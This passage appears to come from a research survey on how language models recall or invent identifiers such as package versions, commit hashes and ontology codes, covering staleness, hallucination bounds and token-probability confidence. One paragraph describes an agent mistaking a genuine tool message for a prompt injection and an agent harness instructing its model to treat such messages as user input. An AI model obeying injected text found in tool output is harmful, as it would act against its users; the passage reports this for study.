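The models didn't choose all of these versions. When a model gave no version, the study checked the newest release and added it to the total if it was vulnerable. In the requirements format, GPT-5.4 declared only 176 versions, but the study counted 427 vulnerable ones for it. This rule must also account for at least part of the total for Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version in the comment format, because that version appears in the results for all ten models, including GPT-5.4, whose training data ended before it was released.

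The rule matters less for models that declared nearly every version. The four models that declared versions for more than 90% of library uses still had vulnerable versions in 46.2% to 52.1% of tasks. But PinTrace includes only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so these rates shouldn't be applied to code in general. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that agents introduced versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases in real proposed code changes, compared with 1.6% for people. That study counted only vulnerabilities that were already public when the author proposed the change.

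A version may also be incompatible with the code, another package or the user's version of Python. Versions declared in comments caused installation to fail in 124 of GPT-5.4's 1,000 tasks and 472 of Qwen3-235B's. Python 3.12 removed distutils, which many old packages need during installation. On a second set of programming tasks, 90.77% of DeepSeek V3.2's answers passed the installation and compatibility checks under Python 3.10, but only 34.19% did under Python 3.12. The version strings were the same in both cases, so looking up the version alone could not have revealed the difference.

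Wang and colleagues tested whether the version or the code was at fault by keeping the code fixed and trying up to three releases on either side of the failing version. They included only failures where none of the declared versions had a known vulnerability. A nearby release fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. They conclude that version choice is the main cause of the failures. This conclusion is reasonable for the models near 50%, since a wider search might have fixed more, but much less certain for GPT-5.4, at 17%. Supplying suitable versions in the prompt helped far more than telling the models to avoid vulnerable ones.

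### Why memory can't supply the latest version

How soon a remembered "latest version" goes out of date depends on how often the library changes. Suppose that new versions come out at random times, at an average rate of λ per month. The chance that the newest version at the model's training cutoff is still the newest *m* months later is

$$P(\text{still newest}) = e^{-\lambda m}$$

If a library has a new release every two months on average, the chance that a given version is still the latest after six months is about 5%. The model's confidence that a version is the latest should therefore fall as time passes, however reliably it reproduces the number. To adjust its confidence this way, the model needs today's date and a rough idea of how often the library changes.

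Current coding agents still sometimes rely on memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as agents on 60 programming tasks, repeating each task three times. They counted a declared version as stale if it excluded the newest release. Among runs where the agent declared the package in question, Opus gave a stale version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

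The rate of stale versions depended heavily on the tools available. On PyPI, neither agent gave a stale version, mostly because they added packages with a command that looks up the newest release in the registry. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a code repository, has no such command. Both agents wrote its versions from memory, and all 30 runs by each agent gave stale versions. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was v7.0.1.

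For Maven, the main Java package system, Opus looked up versions in 24 of 30 runs and had 6 stale results. DeepSeek looked them up in only 14 of 30 runs and had 19 stale results. Some of DeepSeek's lookups also failed because it used a search service with an out-of-date index. Both agents sometimes chose an old release of the programming language Kotlin because the project had to run on an old version of Java, so not every stale version was a mistake.

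A model can also doubt a correct version number because the version is new. Sharma and colleagues repeated the tasks with a program that rejected stale versions and supplied the newest ones. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek suspected that the program's message was a prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. In one case it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". A model can't infer that a release is fake because it has never seen it, since the release may have come out after the model's training cutoff. Opus did not suspect an injection, but its software included an instruction to treat these messages as coming from the user, so the difference may have little to do with calibration.

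### What a hash leaves to guess

Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes to code, identifies each saved change, or commit, by a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits. Each digit has 16 possible values, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible hashes, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Git calculates the hash from the saved files, the author, the date, the message and the previous commit's hash. Knowing the hash for one release doesn't help predict the next one.

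Partial knowledge of a commit hash helps very little. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it would get all 40 right about 67% of the time. At 95% per digit, it would do so about 13% of the time. In GitHub Actions, the model also can't give only the digits it remembers, because GitHub no longer accepts shortened hashes there (GitHub, 2021).

A model can recall a hash, calculate it, or copy it from text in its context. If it does none of these, it has invented the hash.

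Agents need hashes more often as developers adopt safer practices. A GitHub Actions workflow can refer to an action by a version label, but the action's owner can later move that label to different code. GitHub recommends using a commit hash because it always refers to the same code. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that hashes were becoming more common relative to version labels.

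No published study seems to have measured how often models invent commit hashes, container digests (which identify packaged software) or checksums (which show whether a file has changed). The case against trusting a hash recalled by a model rests mostly on the reasoning above, with some support from related experiments and a few incidents.

### Recalled hashes

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for signs that BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, had memorised hashes. They took hashes from the Stack Exchange part of its training data (the network that includes Stack Overflow) and compared how well the model predicted each one with how well it predicted random strings of the same length.

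"Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks" reports that a statistical test could reliably detect hashes that appeared at least 90 times in BLOOM-176B's training data. Some rarer hashes also gave a strong signal, including a 128-digit SHA-512 hash that appeared only 12 times. Long hashes are easier to detect partly because the test averages over more tokens, so easier detection doesn't mean that the model remembered them better. Repeats within a single document seemed to help detection less than repeats across many documents.

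Detecting a trace of a hash in a model is much easier than getting the model to recite it. A model may assign the real string a slightly higher probability than a random one and still get most of the digits wrong. The threshold of 90 repetitions therefore doesn't indicate when recall becomes reliable, and a newer model could need fewer. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found that models can learn random strings through repeated training, even when the strings sit inside ordinary text. Recall is difficult more because most hashes appear too rarely than because models can't store them.

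A model might well have memorised the hash for an old release of a popular GitHub action, because people copy it into many public projects. The hash for a new release is likely to appear less often in the training data, and can't appear at all if the release came after the training cutoff. The hashes the model recalls best may therefore be correct, but for versions people should no longer use.

A test of recall has to account for how likely a model is to have seen the answer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) sets the difficulty of its hash questions on this basis. The easy ones ask for hashes of well-known short strings such as "hello", and the hardest use altered hash functions whose outputs no model could have memorised.

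### Calculated hashes

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether a model could calculate a hash step by step using MD5, an older hash function that produces 32 digits. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b short texts whose hashes it was unlikely to have memorised. Simple tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry four numbers from step to step. A full calculation took 196 calls, so if each were 99% reliable, about 14% of runs would succeed.

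With one hosting provider, the model produced a hash in 34 runs, and 21 of those hashes (62%) were correct. It produced no hash in another 71 runs. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, which may be too harsh because some were development runs that the researchers stopped. The 13 wrong hashes are a more serious problem for users because they had the same form as the correct ones.

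Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and took the majority answer. They report that the individual steps were usually right, but give no separate success rate for complete hashes. Neither setup tests whether a model can calculate a hash in a single answer, without tools or help from another copy.

Computing a hash through repeated model calls is an impressive test of keeping track of numbers, but a poor way to get a checksum. The texts tested were at most 55 bytes long. A one-megabyte file would take about three million calls this way, whereas an ordinary program can hash it almost instantly. For a commit hash, the model would also need the exact contents and details of the commit, which it doesn't have if it is trying to remember the hash of someone else's release.

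### Invented hashes

*memory* (AceHack, 2026), a note that a developer added to a GitHub project, describes an automated job that referred to the action `upload-artifact` by a hash that supposedly belonged to version 5.1.0. GitHub couldn't find the hash, so every run of the job failed before doing any work. According to the note, a model invented the hash. Another file in the same project already contained a working hash for a newer version of the action, which the model could have copied.

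A second incident is harder to interpret. *When git Short Hashes Lie*, a blog post by timetobuildbob, compares a hash recorded in one project with the correct hash of the intended commit. The first eight digits match, and nearly all the others differ. The post attributes the match to a coincidence between two real commits, but the chance that any given pair would share the first eight digits is about 1 in 4.3 billion. It seems more likely that a model or a person had a shortened hash and made up the rest.

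Models also invent other kinds of technical string when they can't work out the answer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether models could recover internet addresses hidden in scrambled or encrypted code. When they failed, they often gave addresses from the ranges reserved for private networks, which look plausible in almost any program. Hashes have no equivalent default, but the result suggests that a model that can't calculate a string may give a familiar-looking one without reporting failure.

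### When the mistake becomes visible

A wrong checksum is relatively safe if a program verifies it. Mozilla's *Subresource Integrity* describes a web standard that lets a page specify the hash a downloaded file must match. If a model generates the wrong hash, the browser rejects the correct file, which may break the page but doesn't let a harmful file through.

A commit hash specifies which code the software should fetch. An invented hash should fail, as it did for AceHack, but the hash of a real but unintended commit will fetch that commit's code without warning. Developers often write the version in a comment beside the hash, but GitHub ignores comments when it runs the job, so the comment may not match the hash.

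| What the model gives | What usually happens |
|---|---|
| A version that never existed | Installation fails |
| An old or vulnerable version | It may install and run normally |
| An invented checksum | Verification rejects the correct file |
| An invented commit hash | The software can't find the code |
| The hash of the wrong commit | The wrong code runs |

These failures reveal a wrong string only if software uses it. If a model puts an invented checksum in a security report or an installation guide, nobody may notice until a reader tries to verify a file against it.

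## Testing common and rare identifiers separately

Two studies asked GPT-4o for the codes of Gene Ontology (GO) terms that name parts of a cell, such as "nucleus". It got 35.6% of 1,839 terms right in the test by Pericharla and colleagues, but only 17.8% of 4,023 in the test by Hier and colleagues. Curators had used about 1,835 of the 4,023 terms to describe a protein, so the smaller test probably left out the terms nobody had used. Adding some 2,200 obscure terms halved the model's accuracy but barely changed the number of right answers, which was roughly 655 in the smaller test and 716 in the larger one.

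Overall accuracy and measures of calibration both depend heavily on the mix of common and rare identifiers in the test. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 common codes right and 10 of 100 rare ones. If it gives every answer 45% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole test is zero, even though its confidence is 35 points too low on the common codes and 35 points too high on the rare ones.

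A discrimination score for the whole test can mislead in the same way. If the model instead gives 80% confidence to every common code and 10% to every rare one, its AUROC is 0.85 over the whole test but only 0.5 within each group. Its confidence separates common codes from rare ones but doesn't help identify the 20 common codes it got wrong.

A *stratified* test groups identifiers by frequency and reports accuracy, ECE and AUROC for each group. Ontology codes are best suited to this test because a model has to recall them from memory to answer correctly.

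### Estimating how often a model has seen a code

The relevant frequency is how often a code appears beside its name, which can be tiny even when the name is common. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, tested GPT-4 on 18,800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). Searching PubMed Central for a term returned 22,255 results on average, while searching for its code returned about one. The correlation with whether GPT-4 answered correctly was 0.33 for the code's count and only 0.03 for the term's count.

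Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate the frequency from other sources. Bombieri and colleagues used Google's counts of web pages that contain both the exact name and the exact code. This measures the pair directly, but Google doesn't disclose how its search works. The counts still seem reasonable. For Pythia-12B, an open model trained partly on PubMed text, they tracked accuracy on GO codes about as well as counts from PubMed did (rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.87).

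Literature counts are easier to reproduce. Do and colleagues searched PubMed Central for the code alone, reasonably assuming that an arbitrary code seldom appears without its name. This count by itself predicted GPT-4's success with an AUROC of 0.83 on HPO and 0.90 on GO. But most HPO codes appear in hardly any articles, and the count can't rank those that appear in none. The cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones was only two search results.

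Hier and colleagues used annotation counts, which record how often curators have attached a term to a disease or protein. These counts can distinguish among codes that articles hardly ever mention, but they come from databases that may not have been in the training text. On HPO, annotation and literature counts correlated at only 0.56, so a careful test would group the codes by each count separately and check that the conclusions hold.

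Pericharla and colleagues ranked identifiers by literature count, split them into 20 equal groups and drew ten from each, which guarantees a sample with both common and rare identifiers. But when a large share of the identifiers have a count of zero, many of the groups contain only those. It makes more sense to put all the identifiers with a count of zero in one group and divide the rest by order of magnitude.

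Groups of rare identifiers also need to be large. Hier and colleagues found that models gave the right code for only 0.3% of the HPO terms that curators had never used. At that rate, a test would need about 3,300 such terms to yield ten right answers, and ten is still too few for a reliable AUROC. Comparing a model's average confidence on the group with its accuracy takes far fewer terms.

### Results from models of 2023 and 2024

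Bombieri and colleagues divided the codes of GO and the ICD-10 disease classification into 50 groups by how often they appear on the web. The table gives each model's overall accuracy and the rank correlation between a group's popularity and the model's accuracy on it.

| Model | GO accuracy | GO correlation | ICD-10 accuracy | ICD-10 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 12.7% | 0.98 | 37.5% | 0.92 |
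| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version) | 6.1% | 0.99 | 24.9% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.4% | 0.92 | 6.5% | 0.90 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.7% | 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.69 |

GPT-4 got every code right in some of the most popular Gene Ontology (GO) groups. It got only 1.3% right on Uberon (animal anatomy) and 0.7% on Wikidata (general knowledge), two vocabularies whose codes seldom appear beside their names online. The other three models' answers about popular codes also changed less than those about less popular ones when the testers made the sampling more random or translated the prompt.

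These correlations compare group averages, which smooth out differences between individual codes. This is partly why they look stronger than the 0.33 that Do and colleagues found. Popularity predicts a model's performance on a group of codes much better than it predicts whether the model will get a particular code right.

The ICD-10 scores also somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. The longest codes, which belong to the most specific diseases, were left out of the test to save money. And the codes aren't fully arbitrary, since related diseases share their first characters. This may be why wrong answers were closer to the right code for popular diseases, with correlations above 0.9 for all four models.

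When the weaker models couldn't produce the right code, they tended to give a popular one instead. Pythia-12B gave only 1,353 different codes for 42,854 GO terms, and the codes it repeated most were disproportionately popular ones. GPT-4 gave 12,308 and showed no such preference on GO. A tester should therefore group answers by the frequency of the right code, because grouping them by the frequency of the model's answer would put many failures on rare terms in the common group.

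The test by Hier and colleagues, from September 2025, used two models released in 2024. On 18,988 HPO terms, GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% and Llama 3.1 405B for 9.3%. Curators had never used 40.4% of these terms. Since the models got almost none of those right, GPT-4o's accuracy on the terms curators had used must have been about 15%.

The regression that predicted GPT-4o's success with an AUROC of 0.95 used nine features, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of frequency alone. The strongest features were the annotation count, whether the term had any annotations, and whether the code began with 000. The length of the term and its position in the hierarchy added little. At its standard cut-off, the regression identified only 48% of the codes that GPT-4o got right, and it was better at identifying the codes that GPT-4o got wrong.

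### Newer models

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, published in November 2026, has the most direct evidence on recent models. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary whose codes end in a check digit. It doesn't report accuracy by code frequency, but two of its results are relevant.

Models invented codes more often for concepts deep in the SNOMED CT hierarchy, which are more specific and so probably rarer. But depth predicted little on HPO, so it isn't a reliable substitute for a frequency count. The phrases most likely to produce an invented code included WBC, MCV and MCHC, abbreviations for routine blood measurements. Hospital staff write these often, but presumably not with a SNOMED CT code beside them. If so, newer models share the weakness Do and colleagues found in GPT-4, where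 a common name didn't help if the code was rare.

No published study seems to have repeated the frequency analysis on a 2026 model, so it is unclear how rare a code these models can recall. They have probably memorised more codes than GPT-4o, since larger models did better in all the older tests.

Far more is known about what happens when software supplies the codes. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves up to 20 candidate HPO entries for a phrase and has a model choose among them. On a sample of 2,100 phrases, the system chose the right entry 88.6% of the time with Claude Opus 5, 87.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.5% with the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. Always taking the top retrieved entry was right about 83% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from retrieval.

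These scores aren't comparable to GPT-4o's 8.8%, because the phrases came from medical texts rather than the whole ontology. When the model no longer had to remember the code, accuracy still varied with the wording of the phrase. It was 99.9% when the phrase exactly matched one of the entry's names and 58.1% when the two had no words in common. A test of a retrieval system should therefore group phrases by how closely they match the entry's names, as well as by how common the code is.

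### Identifiers with meaningful names

Do and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the gene symbols and accession numbers of about 4,000 human proteins. An example of a gene symbol is GFAP, for glial fibrillary acidic protein, while an accession number is an arbitrary code in the UniProtKB database. GPT-4 got 95% of the symbols right but only 46% of the accession numbers. Accuracy on accession numbers rose with their frequency, while accuracy on symbols did not correlate with it.

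The test can't show whether frequency matters for meaningful names, because it contained no rare ones. The average gene symbol had 11,366 search results, against 29 for the average accession number, and even the least common groups of symbols averaged more than 100. The test also covered only the most heavily annotated proteins, leaving out about 16,000 others. GPT-4 may have done well on symbols because they resemble the protein names, because they are common, or both.

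Pericharla and colleagues (October 2025) tried to separate these explanations by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 200 pairs per vocabulary. Each pair appeared in five wordings, and training made 20 passes over the data.

| Task | Training pairs that became right | Held-back pairs that became right | Held-back pairs that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GO term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
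| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

Only the gene tasks improved on unseen pairs. On GO, training on some codes seems to have made the model worse at recalling others. Before training, it got 2.4% of the held-back codes right, and after training it got three-quarters of those wrong.

The model may have improved on genes because the extra training helped it retrieve pairs it had already learned, rather than because it worked out symbols it had never seen. Pericharla and colleagues expected the held-back pairs to have appeared in the model's original training text. They also found that the model's internal representations of a protein name and its own symbol were slightly more alike than those of mismatched pairs, but found no such difference for GO or HPO codes. This fits the idea that meaning helps, but the similarity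 could also come from the model often seeing the name and symbol together.

GO and HPO codes are equally arbitrary, yet the model learned 77% of the GO codes and 2.5% of the HPO codes. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the gap to the rarity of HPO codes in the original training text. The training settings probably contributed, since Llama 3.1 8B did learn HPO codes in the later experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi.

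Accuracy also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of HPO terms, but the right term for only 0.2% of HPO codes. One likely reason is that authors usually write the term before the code. Asking a model what its own code stands for is therefore a poor way to check the answer.

### The singleton rate

Rarity would cause errors even in a model that learned perfectly from error-free text. The argument for this relies on a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed.

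Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements that each give one term's code. Of these, 200 give a code that appears nowhere else in the text, and the other 800 give the codes of 100 well-known terms, eight times each. The *singleton rate* is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. It is easy to confuse with the share of distinct codes that appear only once, which is 200 out of 300.

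If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that its code is missing from the remaining 999. A new statement from the same source should be much like the one removed, so there is also about a 20% chance that it will give a code the model has never seen. This is the Good-Turing estimate, and it becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

The singletons only provide an estimate here. Even if the model memorised all 200, it would still have no record of the codes that never appeared.

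### What a calibrated model must get wrong

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a lower bound on errors. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets,

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents. The bound relies on several assumptions:

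- The documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- Each document contains at most one fact, and all of the facts are true.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- Nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true, or likely to appear more often, than another.
- The model generates statements freely, without a question to answer.

Here, a model is "calibrated" if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the source of its training text. This definition concerns how often the model produces a statement, not the confidence expressed in its output.

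If 20% of new statements from the source would be ones the model hasn't seen, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must also be unseen statements. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of the possibilities are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false too.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Their *arbitrary-facts* theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. There is only one way to write each answer, and the training text contains only right answers and admissions of ignorance. The test questions come up as often as they did in training. Then, with at least 99% probability,

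$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ sr-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here *sr* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. Among answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*, it is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training source. Ordinary pretraining should keep *δ* small, because if the totals differed, the model could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities.

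Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate. The next table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20%, an ontology of 19,000 codes and a perfectly calibrated model (*δ* = 0).

| Training examples (*N*) | The error rate must be at least | A calibrated model can achieve at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.2% | 21.3% |
| 100 million | 18.5% | 20.1% |
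| 10 billion | 19.8% | 20.0% |

A calibrated base model that always answers should get about 20% of such questions wrong. It can correctly answer the roughly 80% of questions about codes it has seen, but for the rest it has to guess among 19,000 codes.

For a small vocabulary, the formula may guarantee nothing. The HPO's disease database has 272,060 annotations. If these were all the training examples, the formula's third term alone would be 21 percentage points, more than the singleton rate in this example. Based on the Good-Turing estimate, 20% would still be a sensible guess.

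The 20% also applies only when questions come up as often as they did in training, where well-known terms dominate. A test like the one by Hier and colleagues asks about every term once, so obscure terms count for much more and the error rate should be higher.

The theorem's assumptions fit ontology codes well but not package names, which a model can often guess. Models also do much worse than the theory requires, because they forget things they have seen. The Llama model saw each training pair 100 times and still missed about a fifth of the GO codes. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear more than once in training, and they suggest that most references to publications appear more than once. Errors on those references must have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

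### Why a model can still abstain

"I don't know" is not an error under the theorem, so a model could avoid every mistake by saying it whenever a question concerns an unseen fact. In the example, it would answer 80% of the questions and abstain on the other 20%. This is consistent with the bound because the model would no longer match its training text, which nearly always gives an answer. Its *δ* would be about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves a lower bound of zero.

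A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents an answer, so Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate text but haven't had further training. Whether later training teaches a model to abstain depends partly on whether developers' scoring rules reward abstaining.

A model that always answers can still have low confidence when it is wrong. For an unseen term, an ideal calibrated model would spread its probability evenly over all 19,000 codes. Any code it gave would then have a string probability of about 0.005%, and a user who could see that number would know not to trust the code.

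### Testing the theory and its assumptions

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller increase is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

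They then trained four small language models on invented biographies, and the models again made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. In one version, they deliberately made the model less calibrated by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. With this change, T5-small produced about 40% fewer false statements.

That result is of limited use for identifiers. The model made fewer false statements when writing freely, probably because it mostly stated the facts it had seen most often. When asked for a particular person's details, it was about as accurate as before. A model that mostly states facts about common diseases doesn't help someone who needs the code for a rare one. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition near the end of training increased false statements, and repetition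 at the start cut them by only 8% to 10%.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked which of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions are needed. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it produces a statement that wasn't in its training data. They keep only the assumptions that facts are rare among possible statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. From these they prove that almost all new statements a model produces will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Giving up calibration helps only if it stops the model from producing new statements.

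Das and Srivastava also drop the assumption that unseen facts are equally frequent on average. Without it, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds becomes meaningless once the training set is large enough, but Das and Srivastava show that more data still can't eliminate the errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Their result becomes very weak when expressed in terms of how much the training data has missed. For 19,000 facts and a calibrated model, missing 20% would guarantee only that the error rate is at least about 0.001%. Their work is better evidence that some errors must remain than for any particular error rate.

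For identifiers, the most important assumption is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is nearly right for ontology codes and hashes, where a new pairing of name and string is almost certainly wrong, but it fails for package names and version numbers. A stratified test of ontology codes can therefore include codes that the registry added after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have seen these codes, so it should abstain or give a confidence close to zero unless it looks them up.

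## Reading confidence from token probabilities

Estimating a model's uncertainty about a string from its token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them. But some common ways of combining these probabilities make a doubtful string look reliable, and the training that turns a base model into a chatbot often weakens the link between token probabilities and accuracy.

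### From tokens to a string

String probability, the product of the token probabilities, follows from the chain rule:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *t₁* to *tₙ* are the tokens. Each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens, so the formula holds even if the tokens aren't independent.

Suppose a model gives the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) code for ataxia in five tokens:

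| Token | HP | : | 000 | 125 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The product is 0.19, so the model would give this exact code in about 19% of samples if asked the same question many times. Many studies instead use the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here it is the fifth root of the product, or 0.71. Someone who read 0.71 as the chance that the code is correct would trust a string that the model would produce only about 19% of the time.

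| Summary | Value here | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Product (string probability) | 0.19 | Which token is doubtful |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | A few doubtful tokens among many safe ones |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.77 | The same, to a greater degree |
| Minimum | 0.40 | Doubt that builds up over several tokens |
| First token below 0.9 | 0.40 | Any doubt after that token |

Length normalisation stops long answers from scoring badly just because they are long. For an identifier, the length penalty is appropriate, because every token has to be right and a longer string has more tokens that could be wrong.

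Familiar prefixes make averages a less reliable measure of confidence. Each HPO code also has a web address, made of a fixed prefix and the same seven digits. Suppose the prefix adds ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The product falls slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17, but the geometric mean rises from 0.71 to 0.89, even though the probabilities of the digits have not changed. A well-known domain name raises the average for a URL in the same way. The minimum token probability avoids this problem but does not capture uncertainty spread across many tokens. For example, ten tokens at 0.90 each have a minimum of 0.90 but a product of only 0.35.

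The product must also include the probability that the next token ends the string, for example with a quotation mark or a new line. Without that factor, the probability of `4.8.0` would include answers that continue past it, such as `4.8.0.74`, which is a different version of OpenCV.

### Where the doubt appears

The first wrong token is often the easiest to detect. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied answers that four open models had based on supplied documents. Annotators had marked the passages in these answers that the documents didn't support. The model's uncertainty at the first token of a marked passage distinguished that token from ordinary ones with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens in the passage the AUROC was barely above 0.5.

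A model may assign high probability to the end of a wrong string because its earlier mistakes make the rest predictable. For example, if it picks the wrong middle digits of a code, those digits may match a different, real code, whose last digit it can supply with confidence. High probability at the end of a string is therefore weak evidence that the string is right. The product of all the token probabilities still includes the low probability from the point where the model went wrong.

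For short trivia answers, the first token alone can be enough to estimate confidence. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured how widely three small open models spread their probability over the 100 most likely first tokens of an answer. This measure had a mean AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for sampling ten more answers and checking whether they meant the same thing.

The probability of an identifier's first token is usually a poor guide to the model's confidence in the rest. An HPO code starts with `HP`, a DOI with `10.` and most URLs with `https`, whether or not the model can recall what follows. A test on identifiers would have to skip these fixed parts, much as Gabriel and Wang skipped labels such as "Answer:". The only doubtful token can be the last one. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) give the example "born in 2002", where only the final "02" may be wrong,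 in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of token uncertainties in an answer with the one expected from correct output, instead of reducing them to a single summary statistic. This comparison is less informative for a five-token code, which provides only five values.

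### One right spelling

The probability of a single sentence is a poor measure of a model's confidence in the claim it expresses, because the probability is split among many wordings. If a model could state the same fact in ten ways, each with a probability of 9%, it would state the fact 90% of the time. An ontology code has only one accepted spelling, so its probability isn't split this way.

Other identifiers have more than one correct form. One web page can have several working addresses, with or without `www` or a final slash, and a paper has both a DOI link and a page on its publisher's site. If a model gives three addresses for the right page with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 15%, it will be right 90% of the time, but its most likely string has a probability of only 40%. Python's rules treat versions 2.0 and 2.0.0 as the same release, and PyPI ignores the difference between a hyphen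 and an underscore in a package name. A confidence estimate should add the probabilities of strings that the registry treats as equivalent, but not those of strings it treats as different, such as OpenCV 4.8.0 and 4.8.0.74.

A model can also write the same string with different tokens. For example, it can write 0001251 as 000, 125 and 1 or as 0, 001 and 251. The string's full probability is the sum of the probabilities of every split. The usual split normally accounts for most of that sum, but someone scoring a string the model didn't write has to split it the way the model would.

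According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), Gemini exposed no token probabilities at the time, and ChatGPT's interface gave them for at most the five most likely tokens at each position. Calculating a string's probability requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, so a short list is often enough, but not for Gabriel and Wang's measure, which uses 100.

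### Why the probabilities might match accuracy

The chain rule does not guarantee that strings with a probability of 19% will be right 19% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers a theory of when probability and accuracy should match.

Their theory starts with a *collapsing function*, *B*, which sorts a model's possible answers to a question into groups. For a question about the capital of France, *B* might put "Paris" and "It's Paris" in one group and "Rome" in another. The probability of group *k* is the total probability of all the answers *z* in it:

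$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The model's prediction is the group with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. The model is calibrated with respect to the grouping *B* if this confidence matches how often the top group is right. The same model can be calibrated for one grouping and not for another.

The next step connects calibration with training. A base model learns by reducing its *loss*, the average of −log(probability) for the text that actually came next. Suppose that its top group has 70% of the probability on some set of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Moving ten percentage points from the top group to the others, while keeping the proportions within each, would lower the average loss on those questions by

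$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to *B* if and only if no adjustment of this type, based only on its confidence in the top group, would reduce its loss.

They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement the model can easily learn. This is plausible, and earlier work proves a weaker version, but it hasn't been proved for real language models.

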